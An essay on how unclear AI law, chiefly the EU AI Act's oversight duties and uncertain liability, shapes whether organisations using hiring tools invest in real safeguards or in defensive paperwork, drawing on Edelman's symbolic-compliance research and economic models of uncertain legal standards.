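# How legal ambiguity changes what deployers do about AI oversight

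## What deployers must do, and where the law is unclear

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence license it from another company and use it for their own tasks, such as screening job applicants or sorting insurance claims. Lawyers call these organisations deployers, and a growing body of law makes them responsible for overseeing the systems they run. The extent of that responsibility is often unclear. Legal ambiguity means uncertainty about whether a rule applies, what standard of care it sets, or who bears the loss when something goes wrong. Some scholars expect unsure deployers to take more care, while others expect them to produce paperwork that only looks like care.

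An employer that receives more applications than its recruiters can read might buy a tool that compares each CV with the job description and ranks the applicants. The recruiters then interview people from the top of the list. The employer is the deployer, and the company that sells or licenses the tool is the vendor. EU law calls the party that places a system on the market the provider. Procurement means choosing the tool, agreeing the contract and paying for it. Oversight means checking the tool to detect its errors, correct them or stop the tool.

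Suppose the tool ranks women below equally qualified men, and a rejected applicant sues. Liability is the legal duty to pay for that harm or face a penalty. The employer's contract may include an indemnity, which is a promise that the vendor will cover the employer's losses, but the vendor's standard terms may not include one.

### The duties on paper

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets out what this employer would have to do. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, including hiring. Under Article 26, whose official text is on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". They must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and ensure that any input data under their control are relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have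 reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and tell the vendor and the regulator. The employer must also tell applicants that it is using the tool in decisions about them.

Article 14 concerns the system's design, so it falls mainly on the vendor. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

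None of this binds the employer yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but less than a month before that, the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU did this because technical standards and national authorities were both late. Deployers already have one lighter duty, which is to take measures to support "AI literacy" among their staff, though under the amended Article 4 they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

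Data protection law covers part of the interval. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, describes the 2023 Schufa case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as an automated "decision" if it determines the outcome. One could make the same argument about a ranking that recruiters follow without question.

### Whether the rule applies

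An employer first has to work out whether the tool it has bought is high-risk. In the examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page, a tool that scores and ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can override it. Software that extracts information from CVs and files it in a searchable database is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, and an interview scheduler is also exempt. But recruiters search these databases to find candidates, and many search functions list the best matches first. A vendor that adds a relevance score to its CV organiser makes it more like a ranking tool, and it is hard to say at which update the product becomes high-risk.

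The Commission's reading is also provisional. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that such guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Another firm, Ropes & Gray, reports that clients commonly ask whether general tools, such as those that draft job adverts and annual reviews, are high-risk when managers use them in decisions about hiring and firing. Its answer is "generally no", though it warns that the answer is not always clear-cut. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains to employers that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not change a system's classification.

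It can also be unclear whether the Act covers older systems. Under the amended Article 111, it will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before December 2027 only if the system's design changes significantly after that. If one unit was sold in time, later copies of the same type and model get the same exemption. An employer that buys an established ranking tool today may therefore never come under Article 26 unless the vendor redesigns the tool. But software is updated constantly, and vendors and employers may well disagree about which updates count as significant changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

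The employer can change its legal role without meaning to. Chambers notes that the Act treats a downstream company as a provider if it modifies or rebrands a system, and providers have much heavier duties than deployers.

### How much care is enough

Even where the Act applies, Articles 14 and 26 don't specify how many minutes a recruiter should spend on each ranking, or whether anyone must read the CVs at the bottom of the list. Article 14 requires measures "commensurate with the risks" and abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", while Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. This open wording lets one duty fit both a bank and a small workshop, but neither can be sure it has done enough until a regulator or a court decides. Technical standards might have made the duty more precise, but they were late.

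Compliance with Article 14 is also hard to verify. The article requires that someone actually be able to overturn the output, but as Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, an economic model of oversight contracts, an outsider sees only that the employer named someone and that this person attended a course. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, concludes that a regulator can verify the ability no better than a client can. That probably goes too far, because an inspector could slip deliberately wrong rankings into the queue and count how many the recruiters catch. But this test costs far more than asking for a training certificate, and an employer that expects to be asked only for the certificate has a reason to buy the course and do nothing more.

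### Who bears the loss

The European Commission meant to tackle this directly with its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped injured people prove their case through duties to disclose evidence and presumptions about causation. The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and nothing has replaced it. Guests on the October podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describe renewed calls from members of the European Parliament for liability rules, while Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintained that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous AI agents.

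The revised Product Liability Directive remains at EU level, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers, now including software makers, liable for defective products without proof of fault. It also provides for disclosure of evidence and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system stands to benefit, but the rejected applicant gains little or nothing, because the directive compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and discrimination alone does not trigger it.

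She can rely only on equality law, data protection law and national negligence rules, and Chambers warns that the opacity of AI systems makes causation hard to establish under all of them. The employer and vendor may divide the costs by contract, but the contract cannot take away her mandatory protections.

In the United States, deployers' duties come from more sources. Federal civil-rights law forbids employers to discriminate, whatever selection method they use. States and cities add their own laws. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to give notice when they use it. New York City requires a bias audit for some hiring tools, which tests whether a tool selects or scores groups of people at different rates. Courts decide much of the rest after harm has occurred, under general negligence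 law, by judging whether the defendant took the care a reasonable person would have taken, so a deployer learns whether it met that standard years after it chose the tool.

Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. His example is Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and lost. The case is suggestive, but it was decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, whose rulings don't bind American courts. The chatbot also made its promise directly to the customer, whereas in the hiring example a recruiter stands between the tool and the applicant.

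When no statute says who bears a loss, judges have to decide. On 28 May 2026 Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. A search for a certain Munich publisher and the German word for "scam" could return an overview that began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and dubious business practices. The system had mixed the publisher up with other companies, and the article it cited did not mention the publisher.

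The court read the parts of the AI Act already in force as offering victims only a complaint to a market surveillance authority and leaving ordinary remedies untouched, so it applied general tort law. German courts have long held search engines liable only for obvious infringements that someone has reported to them, because search engines list other people's content and nobody could use the internet without them. The Munich judges declined to extend that leniency to overviews. They reasoned that an overview contains new statements, that Google alone controls the algorithms behind it, and that the internet works well without it.

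Google replied that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that whoever makes a false statement is not generally excused because readers could disprove it with further research. Lighter liability would also have left a gap in protection, since the linked websites never made the false statement and the publisher could not have obtained an injunction against them.

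The Munich judgment is an interim ruling by a regional court, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal. The ruling also may not extend to an employer that licenses a ranking tool, because it rests heavily on control. Google built and ran its own system, whereas the employer does not control the tool's algorithm. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reads the judgment more broadly, arguing that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system says. It cites rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that support the same conclusion under different statutes, though the Hamm ruling can still be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. That seems a fair prediction for a company's own chatbot, but how responsibility for the ranking tool is split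 between employer and vendor is still open.

### What a deployer can do about it

An employer with these doubts can, among other things, keep defensive documentation, which means records made mainly to protect the organisation in a later dispute, not to improve the system. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, tells deployers that without an approved note explaining why a system is or is not high-risk, their decision "is not strong enough to defend". That is sound legal advice, but writing the note does not change the system's ranking.

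In nominal human review, a person is formally part of the decision but lacks the time, information or authority to change it. Sociologists use the broader term symbolic compliance for offices, policies and procedures that display obedience to a law without changing the conduct the law targets. Genuine safety investment is spending that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as testing, monitoring or staff able to stop a system. The employer can also avoid the problem by buying the CV organiser instead, describing the ranking tool as milder than it is, or doing without AI.

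One way to tell these measures apart is to ask whether each could have changed an outcome. If the tool ranked a well-qualified woman 140th, the classification note could not have changed her result, and neither could a recruiter who sees only the top twenty names. A recruiter who reads a sample of low-ranked CVs and may add people to the interview list could have changed it. A trial on past applications before the purchase could also have done so, if a bad result would have led the employer to reject the tool.

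Logs pass the test if someone checks them each month for gaps between groups and can have the tool adjusted, but not if nobody opens them. The test is whether oversight can change an outcome, so a reviewer who accepts every ranking does not automatically fail, because the rankings may have been right. A changed outcome may also be a worse one. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," the researcher Johannes Walter says in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, and he adds that people do not always judge an AI system's decisions well. The test is hardest to apply to avoidance. Relabelling the tool changes nothing, while dropping it changes who gets an interview but leaves applicants to unaided recruiters whose biases the employer may never have measured.

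### Why purchasing is a good place to look

Employers seldom admit that they appointed a reviewer for show, but their purchasing records can indicate whether legal doubt has made them more careful. Most of these contracts, vendor questionnaires and budgets are written before anything has gone wrong. *Challenges in AI Public Procurement*, which covers public authorities in Germany, Italy and Spain, describes several places where buyers can address concerns about rights or safety: the technical specification, the criteria for judging bids, and contract clauses on monitoring or access for auditors. If legal doubt leads to real care, we would expect buyers to demand error rates for different groups, use them to choose between bids, and budget for testing. If it leads mostly to self-protection, we would expect the questionnaires to get longer while the same vendors keep winning.

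These records need cautious reading. According to the same study, public buyers often know far less than vendors about what they are buying, so a thin contract may reflect ignorance or weak bargaining power rather than indifference. The EU's model clauses for buying AI also leave liability to other agreements, so a researcher who reads only the clauses won't learn who is liable. Most purchase files end soon after the contract is signed and cannot show whether recruiters went on to follow the ranking. The files also describe ordinary deployers. Laboratories that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) mainly oversee systems they made themselves, which have no purchase files.

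## The view that unclear law produces symbols of compliance

Research on American employers, most of it done before any of them bought AI, gave rise to the suspicion that legal ambiguity leads to longer questionnaires and little else. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not clearly define discrimination. Employers could not tell from the Act, for example, whether a hiring test was unlawful if Black applicants passed it at a lower rate than white applicants, a question the Supreme Court did not answer until 1971.

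The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career studying how employers responded to this kind of doubt. By her account, they interpreted the law to suit themselves, and the courts gradually adopted their interpretation. She called this the endogeneity of law, because part of the law's content comes from inside the organisations it is supposed to govern. In *Working Law* (2016), she uses the idea to explain why virtually every American company has an antidiscrimination policy while women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs.

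### How a policy becomes proof

An employer under a broad new duty has to comply, "or at least appear to comply", as Edelman (1990) wrote in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, while disrupting its own work as little as possible. A visible structure, such as a written policy or a complaints procedure, shows good faith to staff, the public and officials, and can leave the way managers hire and promote largely unchanged.

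Edelman tested this by recording when each of 52 organisations first gave non-union staff a formal way to appeal against a manager's decision. She counted only written procedures with at least two levels of review, which excluded vaguer "open door" policies. No civil rights law required such procedures, yet their number grew exponentially between 1964 and 1983. Large organisations, those close to government and those with a more developed personnel function were the most exposed to public expectations, which helped explain why they adopted the procedures sooner. The procedures were weaker than those unions had negotiated, since fewer allowed a final appeal to an impartial outsider.

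This pattern is consistent with a search for legitimacy, but also with other motives. A large firm may want a formal appeals system because its senior managers no longer know every employee. Edelman conceded that it would be very difficult to separate legitimacy from efficiency or control with this kind of data.

Her best-known article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), studied equal-opportunity offices and written antidiscrimination rules, which are closer to the law's subject. It used a national survey of 346 organisations to model when employers created these structures after the 1964 Act. *Organizations and Law*, an episode of the Talking About Organizations podcast about her work, explains that such a response could become standard because employers were likely to copy another employer's new office if it had survived a legal challenge or never faced one. The article is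 strong evidence that the structures spread but much weaker evidence that they were empty, because Edelman measured when employers created an office, not whether they then promoted more women.

Employers mostly learn about the law from personnel specialists and lawyers, who can make it sound more dangerous than it is. In *Professional Construction of Law*, Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992) studied a doctrine that let some dismissed employees sue if their employer had implicitly promised not to fire them without good cause. They estimated the risk to employers from published cases in six states and compared it with how personnel and law journals described it. They found a "striking disparity", with the journals describing a much larger threat. Published cases leave out settlements, so the true cost to employers was probably higher than the court record suggests. Still, employers who relied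 on the journals would have overestimated the danger, which gave them a good reason to pay personnel specialists and lawyers for protection.

Managers inside the organisation then translate the legal aim into a business one, which Edelman called the managerialization of law. A ban on refusing promotion to women becomes a programme for valuing different backgrounds and working styles, which is easier to persuade a board to accept and involves no accusation against anyone. The aim can change considerably in the process. Critics of diversity training, including Edelman, complained that trainers had stretched "diversity" to include parents and smokers, groups that federal civil rights law does not protect, and so drew attention away from the groups it does.

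The last step takes place in court. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) traced it for one structure, the grievance procedure for discrimination complaints, by comparing the personnel profession's advice and employers' behaviour with court decisions. Personnel writers promoted the procedures as protection against liability when the courts had given them little basis for that claim. The paper called this a rational myth, a plausible story about what works that people accept without testing it. Employers acted on it, and as the procedures became common, judges began to treat them as a sign of fair treatment. By then the advice was at least partly correct, although some courts still held employers liable despite their procedures.

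In 1998 the Supreme Court gave the idea firmer legal standing in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, which allowed employers a defence against some claims of harassment by supervisors. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the remedies on offer. A complaints procedure is the obvious way to show such care. To apply the test properly, a judge must ask whether the procedure worked, but Edelman objects that judges often checked only that it existed.

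In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) measured how often judges deferred to employers' policies and procedures, using a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether each judge only mentioned a structure such as a grievance procedure, treated it as relevant to the outcome, or deferred to it. Deference meant inferring fair treatment from the structure's presence without examining whether it was adequate. It became more common over the period, and was most likely when the plaintiff had little clout and when the case depended on features of the organisation that a judge could not observe directly.

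That last finding matters for AI oversight because a reviewer's real ability to overturn a ranking is similarly hard to observe. The study is limited, though, because most disputes never produce an opinion, and a judge who defers to a policy may still reach the right result. Some employers with good policies do treat people fairly.

### Structures that changed who became a manager

If Edelman's structures were only symbols, the makeup of an employer's workforce should not change after it creates them. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, checked this for seven common diversity programmes, using data on 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They combined employers' annual reports to the federal government, which count managers by race and sex, with a telephone survey about when each workplace started and stopped each programme.

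The statistical model compares each workplace with itself over time and removes trends that affected all workplaces in a given year. This prevents a programme from looking effective just because the company that adopted it had always been unusually welcoming to women. The results are changes in the odds that a manager belongs to a given group, calculated as the share of managers who belong to the group divided by the share who do not.

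| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | no clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training for managers | no clear change | −7% | no clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | no clear change | −8% |
| Networking programmes | +8% | no clear change | −9% |
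| Mentoring programmes | no clear change | +24% | no clear change |

The first three programmes, which all make particular people responsible for progress, produced the broadest gains. Training, the most popular programme that the government did not require, helped none of the three groups. By 2002, 39 per cent of the workplaces offered training, while 11 per cent had full-time diversity staff. An ineffective measure was therefore far more common than an effective one, as we would expect from Edelman's theory.

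Assigning responsibility for diversity also affected how well the other programmes worked. Mentoring showed no clear benefit for Black women in workplaces where nobody was responsible for diversity, but a large benefit where somebody was. Training also did more for white women where somebody was responsible. Kalev and colleagues explain this with Max Weber's idea that executives who want a specialised goal met must appoint specialists and give them authority. Managers drop a shared goal that nobody is specifically responsible for when they are under pressure to meet production targets.

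The gains were small in absolute terms. In the average workplace that set up a diversity committee, the estimated share of managers who were Black women rose from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent, and the share who were white women from 23.0 to 26.2 per cent. "Management" included everyone above first-line supervisor, so the figures can't show whether anyone became an executive. The method also can't rule out that a change in leaders' attitudes caused the gains. For example, a new chief executive who cares about diversity might appoint a committee and promote more women in the same year.

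Even so, the findings rule out the simplest version of the symbolic view, in which offices and plans are all for show. Edelman herself, working with Stephen Petterson, had already found that equal-opportunity departments did not raise diversity by themselves but did expand recruitment programmes, which then raised it. The affirmative action plan is also hard for the theory to explain. Federal contractors write it because the government requires them to, yet modest gains followed for two of the three groups. Unlike most policies, it obliges the employer to count its workforce every year and set numerical goals.

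### Which feature of the law matters most

Edelman identified three features of a law that invite a symbolic response: ambiguity, regulation of an organisation's procedures more than its results, and weak enforcement. Title VII began with all three. Until 1972 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency in charge, could negotiate with employers but not take them to court. Because the three features arrived together and applied to almost every employer, her studies of how structures spread cannot show how much each one contributed.

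Enforcement did vary between workplaces. Kalev and colleagues' model includes each workplace's first compliance review, in which officials inspect a federal contractor's affirmative action efforts, and its first discrimination lawsuit. After a review, the odds of being a manager rose by about 8 per cent for both white women and Black men. After a lawsuit, they rose by about 15 per cent for white women, 4 per cent for Black women and 3 per cent for Black men. Holding a federal contract, which requires affirmative action but doesn't always lead to a review, had no clear benefit for any of these groups, and the odds for Black women fell by about 4 per cent.

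The model already accounts for whether a workplace had an affirmative action plan, so the estimate for contracts leaves out any benefit from prompting workplaces to adopt one. Workplaces also aren't reviewed or sued at random, so these figures need to be interpreted with some care.

Older studies are consistent with this reading. Six of them, covering periods between 1966 and 1980, found that Black employment grew faster at federal contractors than at other firms. The advantage shrank from the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration was cutting regulation, although the presidential order that imposed the duty stayed in force. Kalev and Dobbin (2006) also note in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* that early research credited government reviews with raising the number and rank of Black employees, but they call the evidence since 1980 sparse.

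The emphasis on procedure is harder to assess, because some procedures push an employer towards results. An earlier study of 3,091 contractors found that the hiring goals in their affirmative action plans had positive effects, even though the goals were wildly optimistic and almost no employer met them. A duty to hold a training course sets no such goal. A procedure's effect may therefore depend mainly on whether it makes an organisation examine its own outcomes.

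Contractors did not always obey the federal rules on affirmative action plans, even though the rules were fairly specific. They said that the official in charge must have "the authority, resources, support of and access to top management" needed to make the plan work. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act uses similar language about human overseers. Yet 7 per cent of the contractors in the 708-workplace sample never had a plan, and other research found that many contractors failed to write plans or let them go out of date.

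On this evidence, structures stay empty mainly because enforcement is weak. Ambiguity seems to have a different effect, which is to let employers choose the structure and give advisers something to interpret. It also lets a judge accept a policy as a substitute for fair treatment, which would be difficult under a rule that named a required result. This is an inference, since none of these studies compares a vague rule with a precise one under equal enforcement. If it is right, a government that clarified its AI rules without inspecting anyone would get more uniform paperwork but not much more safety.

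### What the view predicts for AI purchasing

The evidence so far comes from factories, shops and insurers managing their own staff. When a company buys software, by contrast, the vendor can supply the symbol of compliance with the product, as a certificate or a completed questionnaire, so the buyer need not create its own. That should make symbolic compliance easier for deployers than it was for employers in the 1970s. The law professor Ari Waldman has already made a similar argument in another field, corporate privacy programmes.

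The theory is also easy to protect from unwelcome evidence. If a company writes an AI policy, a supporter of the theory can call it symbolic, and if the company then pays for testing, the supporter can call that symbolic too. The theory's predictions therefore have to be about things a researcher could count in purchasing records, and researchers have to state in advance which results would contradict them.

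Edelman's account predicts that AI policies, review committees and vendor questionnaires will appear first among large organisations, public bodies and firms with big legal departments, largely regardless of how much harm their tools could do. If small clinics with risky diagnostic systems regularly take more trouble than banks with meeting schedulers, deployers are responding to actual risk and Edelman's account is wrong about what motivates them.

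The central prediction of the symbolic view is that longer questionnaires won't change what deployers buy. A researcher could test this by following employers that start asking vendors of CV-ranking tools for error rates by sex and race, and comparing them with similar employers that don't ask. If the view is right, the share of tools that the first group rejects, renegotiates or stops using should hardly change, and a clear rise in that share would count against it.

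Research on diversity programmes by Kalev and colleagues suggests that employers that give a particular person the power to block a purchase would make different choices from employers that only train their staff, and that training alone would change little. The AI Act's literacy duty, already in force, gives researchers an early chance to compare the two kinds of employer. The analogy with diversity training is loose, since teaching recruiters how a ranking tool fails is a more concrete task than teaching them to be less biased. If literacy courses alone led buyers to turn down weak tools, the lesson from diversity programmes would not apply here.

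If this view is right, law firms and consultants will probably describe a bigger threat from AI law than the record of fines and judgments supports, as they did with wrongful dismissal. This is still hard to check, because there are few AI judgments to compare the warnings with, and an adviser who warns about a law that has not taken effect isn't necessarily exaggerating.

The delayed European rules could help separate the effects of ambiguity from those of weak enforcement. The missing technical standards will be the same across the EU, but national authorities will probably differ in when they begin inspecting and how actively they do it. If ambiguity is the main cause of empty paperwork, deployers across the EU should move money from documents to testing once the standards are published. If weak enforcement is the main cause, that shift should appear mostly in countries where inspectors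 visit and ask to see what the reviewers changed. A rougher test is already possible in New York City, where the rule on hiring audits leaves employers considerable room to decide whether it covers them.

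## The view that uncertain liability distorts how much care is taken

Economists who study law explain responses to legal doubt by expected costs rather than legitimacy. In their account, an employer compares the cost of a precaution with the expected damages it saves. Doubt about the law changes that expected saving, so the employer may take too little care or, less obviously, too much.

John Calfee, an economist, and Richard Craswell, a lawyer, developed this argument in the 1980s. They presented it to lawyers in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and to economists in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Their working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), gives the mathematics.

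### Why doubt can push care either way

Suppose the employer with the CV-ranking tool spends an amount x on checking it. D(x) is the harm applicants can expect to suffer at that level of care, and P(x) is the chance that the employer will have to pay for it. Both fall as x rises. P falls because a more careful employer is more likely to have met whatever standard the court applies. The employer chooses x to make this sum as small as possible:

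x + P(x)D(x)

The cost to society is x + D(x), because applicants bear any harm the employer doesn't pay for. If everyone knew the legal standard, and it matched the level of care that is best for society, P would drop from 1 to 0 at that level and the employer would choose exactly that level. When the standard is uncertain, P falls gradually as care increases.

The figures below are invented and are in thousands of euros. Under mild doubt, the employer is fairly sure that courts will require it to spend either 20 or 30 on care. Under wide doubt, it has little idea what they will require, and even a careless employer will probably escape liability.

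| Care | Expected harm | Cost to society | Chance of paying, mild doubt | Employer's cost, mild doubt | Chance of paying, wide doubt | Employer's cost, wide doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 0.35 | 35 |
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 0.95 | 67 | 0.30 | 28 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 0.50 | 40 | 0.27 | 30.80 |
| 30 | 33 | 63 | 0.05 | 31.65 | 0.24 | 37.92 |
| 40 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 40 | 0.21 | 46.30 |

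Society does best when the employer spends 20. Under mild doubt the employer spends 30, and under wide doubt it spends 10.

Raising spending on care from 20 to 30 prevents only 7 of harm, so it is a waste for society. Under mild legal uncertainty, though, it cuts the damages the employer can expect to pay from 20 to 1.65, a saving of 18.35. Only 3.50 of that saving comes from reducing harm, and the other 14.85 comes from a lower chance of having to pay for the harm that remains.

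When it is very uncertain what the law requires, spending more on care hardly changes the employer's odds of being held liable. Raising that spending from 10 to 20 would prevent 20 of harm but save the employer only 7.20, because it probably would not have had to pay for that harm anyway. The employer therefore won't spend the extra 10.

Calfee and Craswell derive a general condition for this. At the socially best level of care, the employer has a reason to go further if

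−P′(x)D(x) > 1 − P(x)

The left side is how fast extra care lowers the chance of paying, multiplied by the harm at stake. The right side is the chance of escaping liability. (The paper uses the level of a harmful activity, such as running trains that throw sparks onto fields, instead of the level of care, so its signs are reversed.) Even if courts are equally likely to ask for too much and too little care, firms will usually take too much, unless the best precautions leave almost no risk. A risk-averse firm has even more reason to take too much care.

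Schwartz (1998) concludes in *Legal Error*, an encyclopedia entry on this literature, that uncertain liability normally leads people to take too much care, unless the views of judges and juries vary very widely. If that holds for AI, many deployers that expect to face a court are probably testing their tools more than they need to.

### Paying for all the harm or only the extra harm

That prediction depends on which harm the law makes an employer pay for. In the table, an employer that falls short of the standard pays for all the harm, including harm that proper care would not have prevented. As Schwartz reports, the legal scholars Kahan and Grady objected that courts should, and often do, charge only for the harm caused by the lack of proper care.

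Kahan's example is a fence around a cricket ground. Suppose ten feet is the best height, but every court mistakenly demands eleven. An owner who builds ten feet pays only for injuries from balls that pass between ten and eleven feet, since higher balls would have cleared an eleven-foot fence too. Because ten feet is the best height, those injuries cost less than the extra foot of fence. The owner therefore builds ten feet and pays the occasional claim.

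The same rule, under which the employer pays only for the harm its shortfall added, removes the excess care from the worked example. The odds under mild doubt imply that courts set the standard at 10, 20, 30 or 40 with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent. Spending 20 then costs the employer 23.65 in all, against 30.15 for spending 30, so it chooses 20, which is also the best level for society. Calfee and Craswell found the same in their own model, where this rule leaves only the tendency to take too little care.

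Courts can easily apply the rule to a cricket ball, but a rejected job applicant is harder because they would have to decide whether a better check of the ranking tool would have got her an interview. Schwartz suggests that when such questions are too hard, judges often ignore them and make the defendant pay for everything, which would bring back the incentive to take too much care. But a court could instead dismiss her claim because she cannot prove causation. If applicants usually lose for that reason, P is low however little the employer spends, and the employer is in much the same position as under wide doubt.

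Some duties, such as commissioning a required bias audit, are all or nothing. For these, Schwartz describes a separate group of models in which legal error always reduces compliance. Punishing some who complied and acquitting some who didn't both shrink the difference in expected penalty between complying and not complying, and the employer can't comply a bit more to be safe.

### Vague standards and weak enforcement

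Vague law alone can't easily explain the low odds of liability under wide doubt. An employer that takes no care escapes liability 65 per cent of the time, more likely because few applicants find out what happened or sue. In *Deterrence and Damages*, Craswell (1999) splits the expected penalty into the chance that the offence is detected, the chance of a lawsuit, the chance that the lawsuit succeeds, and the amount awarded. Vagueness mainly affects the chance that the lawsuit succeeds.

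He argues that a firm's behaviour depends on how fast its expected penalty falls as its conduct improves. His example is a firm with a 1 per cent risk of leaking toxic waste. It can change its operations so that a leak would do $5 million of damage instead of $6 million, which is worth $10,000 to society. If the firm has a 25 per cent chance of paying in either case, the change saves it only $2,500. If the change also lowers that chance to 20 per cent, the firm saves $5,000, which is still too weak an incentive. A fall to 10 per cent saves it $10,000, which matches the benefit to society, and a fall to 5 per cent saves it $12,500, which is too strong an incentive.

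The employer example can separate the two problems in the same way. If the odds are the same as under mild doubt but only 35 per cent of wronged applicants sue, the employer's costs become 29.95 for care of 10, 27 for care of 20 and 30.58 for care of 30. It therefore spends 20, which is right for society. The errors cancel out here, though there is no reason to expect that in general. But the example shows that a small chance of being sued need not lead to too little care, provided that taking care still improves the odds substantially.

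Uncertain liability also makes penalties hard to set. The traditional advice is to divide damages by the chance of having to pay them, so a one-in-four chance means damages of four times the harm. Under wide uncertainty, an employer that spends 20 has a 27 per cent chance of paying, so following the advice would mean multiplying damages by 3.7. The employer would then spend 30, which is too much. Multiplying damages by 1.5 would have been enough.

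### A file that lowers the chance of paying

So far the employer can only take care or not. Suppose it can also buy a file of policies, training certificates and vendor questionnaires for 4. The file halves the chance of having to pay but doesn't reduce harm.

Under wide doubt, the employer buys the file and stops taking care. Its total cost falls from 28 to 21.50, made up of 4 for the file and 17.50 in expected damages, while expected harm to applicants rises from 60 to 100. Under mild doubt, the employer doesn't buy the file, because the cheapest combination of file and care would cost 34, compared with 31.65 without the file.

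This result assumes that courts credit the file, though the credit can be less than half. When legal doubt is wide, the file is worth buying once it cuts the chance of liability by about 22 per cent, and the employer stops taking care altogether once the cut exceeds about 41 per cent. If courts gave the file no credit, it would be worth nothing. Krawiec argues in *Organizational Misconduct* (2005) that American courts do give such credit because they lack reliable information about whether compliance programmes work, so firms buy "largely cosmetic" ones. Edelman and her colleagues found that judges often deferred to employers' procedures without examining them, which supports the assumption, at least for employment cases before 2000.

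Krawiec also cites several large studies in which firms with more compliance structures had more misconduct. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a firm already in trouble has more reason to set up a compliance programme.

Weak enforcement makes the file attractive even when the standard is fairly clear. The employer that faces mild doubt but is sued by only 35 per cent of wronged applicants is again an example. Without the file, it spends 20 on care, which is the right amount, and its total cost is 27. If it can buy the file, it does so and takes no care, which lowers its total cost to 21.50. This fits the evidence on American employers, which pointed to weak enforcement as the main reason for empty structures.

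Higher damages don't necessarily help, either. Multiplying them by 1.5 corrected the employer's behaviour under wide doubt, but when the employer can buy the file, it does so and drops back to spending 10. In *Detection Avoidance*, Sanchirico (2006) criticizes theorists of law enforcement for largely ignoring what offenders spend to avoid getting caught. The file is a legal form of such spending, and it becomes more valuable as penalties rise.

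Fixed fines make the problem worse. If the employer would pay the same fine however much harm it did, D drops out of its calculation, and care is worth paying for only if it lowers the chance of a fine. The employer then chooses between care and paperwork based only on which lowers that chance more cheaply.

In this model, however, a file can sometimes benefit society. If it cost 1 instead of 4, the employer under mild doubt would buy it and cut its care from 30 to 20. Society would save 2 overall, because the employer would drop precautions that weren't worth their cost. Some defensive documentation may therefore be a cheap substitute for excessive testing, though applicants would suffer slightly more harm.

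Krawiec would largely remove the credit by making organisations strictly liable. They would pay for harm however careful they had been, so the file would no longer affect whether they were liable. Critics of strict liability reply that it discourages firms from looking for their own misconduct, because whatever they find can be used against them. An employer might well hesitate to test its ranking tool for bias if a rejected applicant could later demand the results. Krawiec would address this by protecting some internal findings from disclosure and reducing penalties for firms whose checks demonstrably uncovered wrongdoing and led to action. An employer would earn credit for a test that led it to fix the tool, but not for having a testing policy.

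The economic account and Edelman's lead to different predictions. If courts announced that they would no longer give weight to AI policies and training certificates, a cost-minimising employer would soon stop paying for them, while an employer that uses them to look legitimate to its staff and the public would keep paying.

### When the vendor controls the evidence

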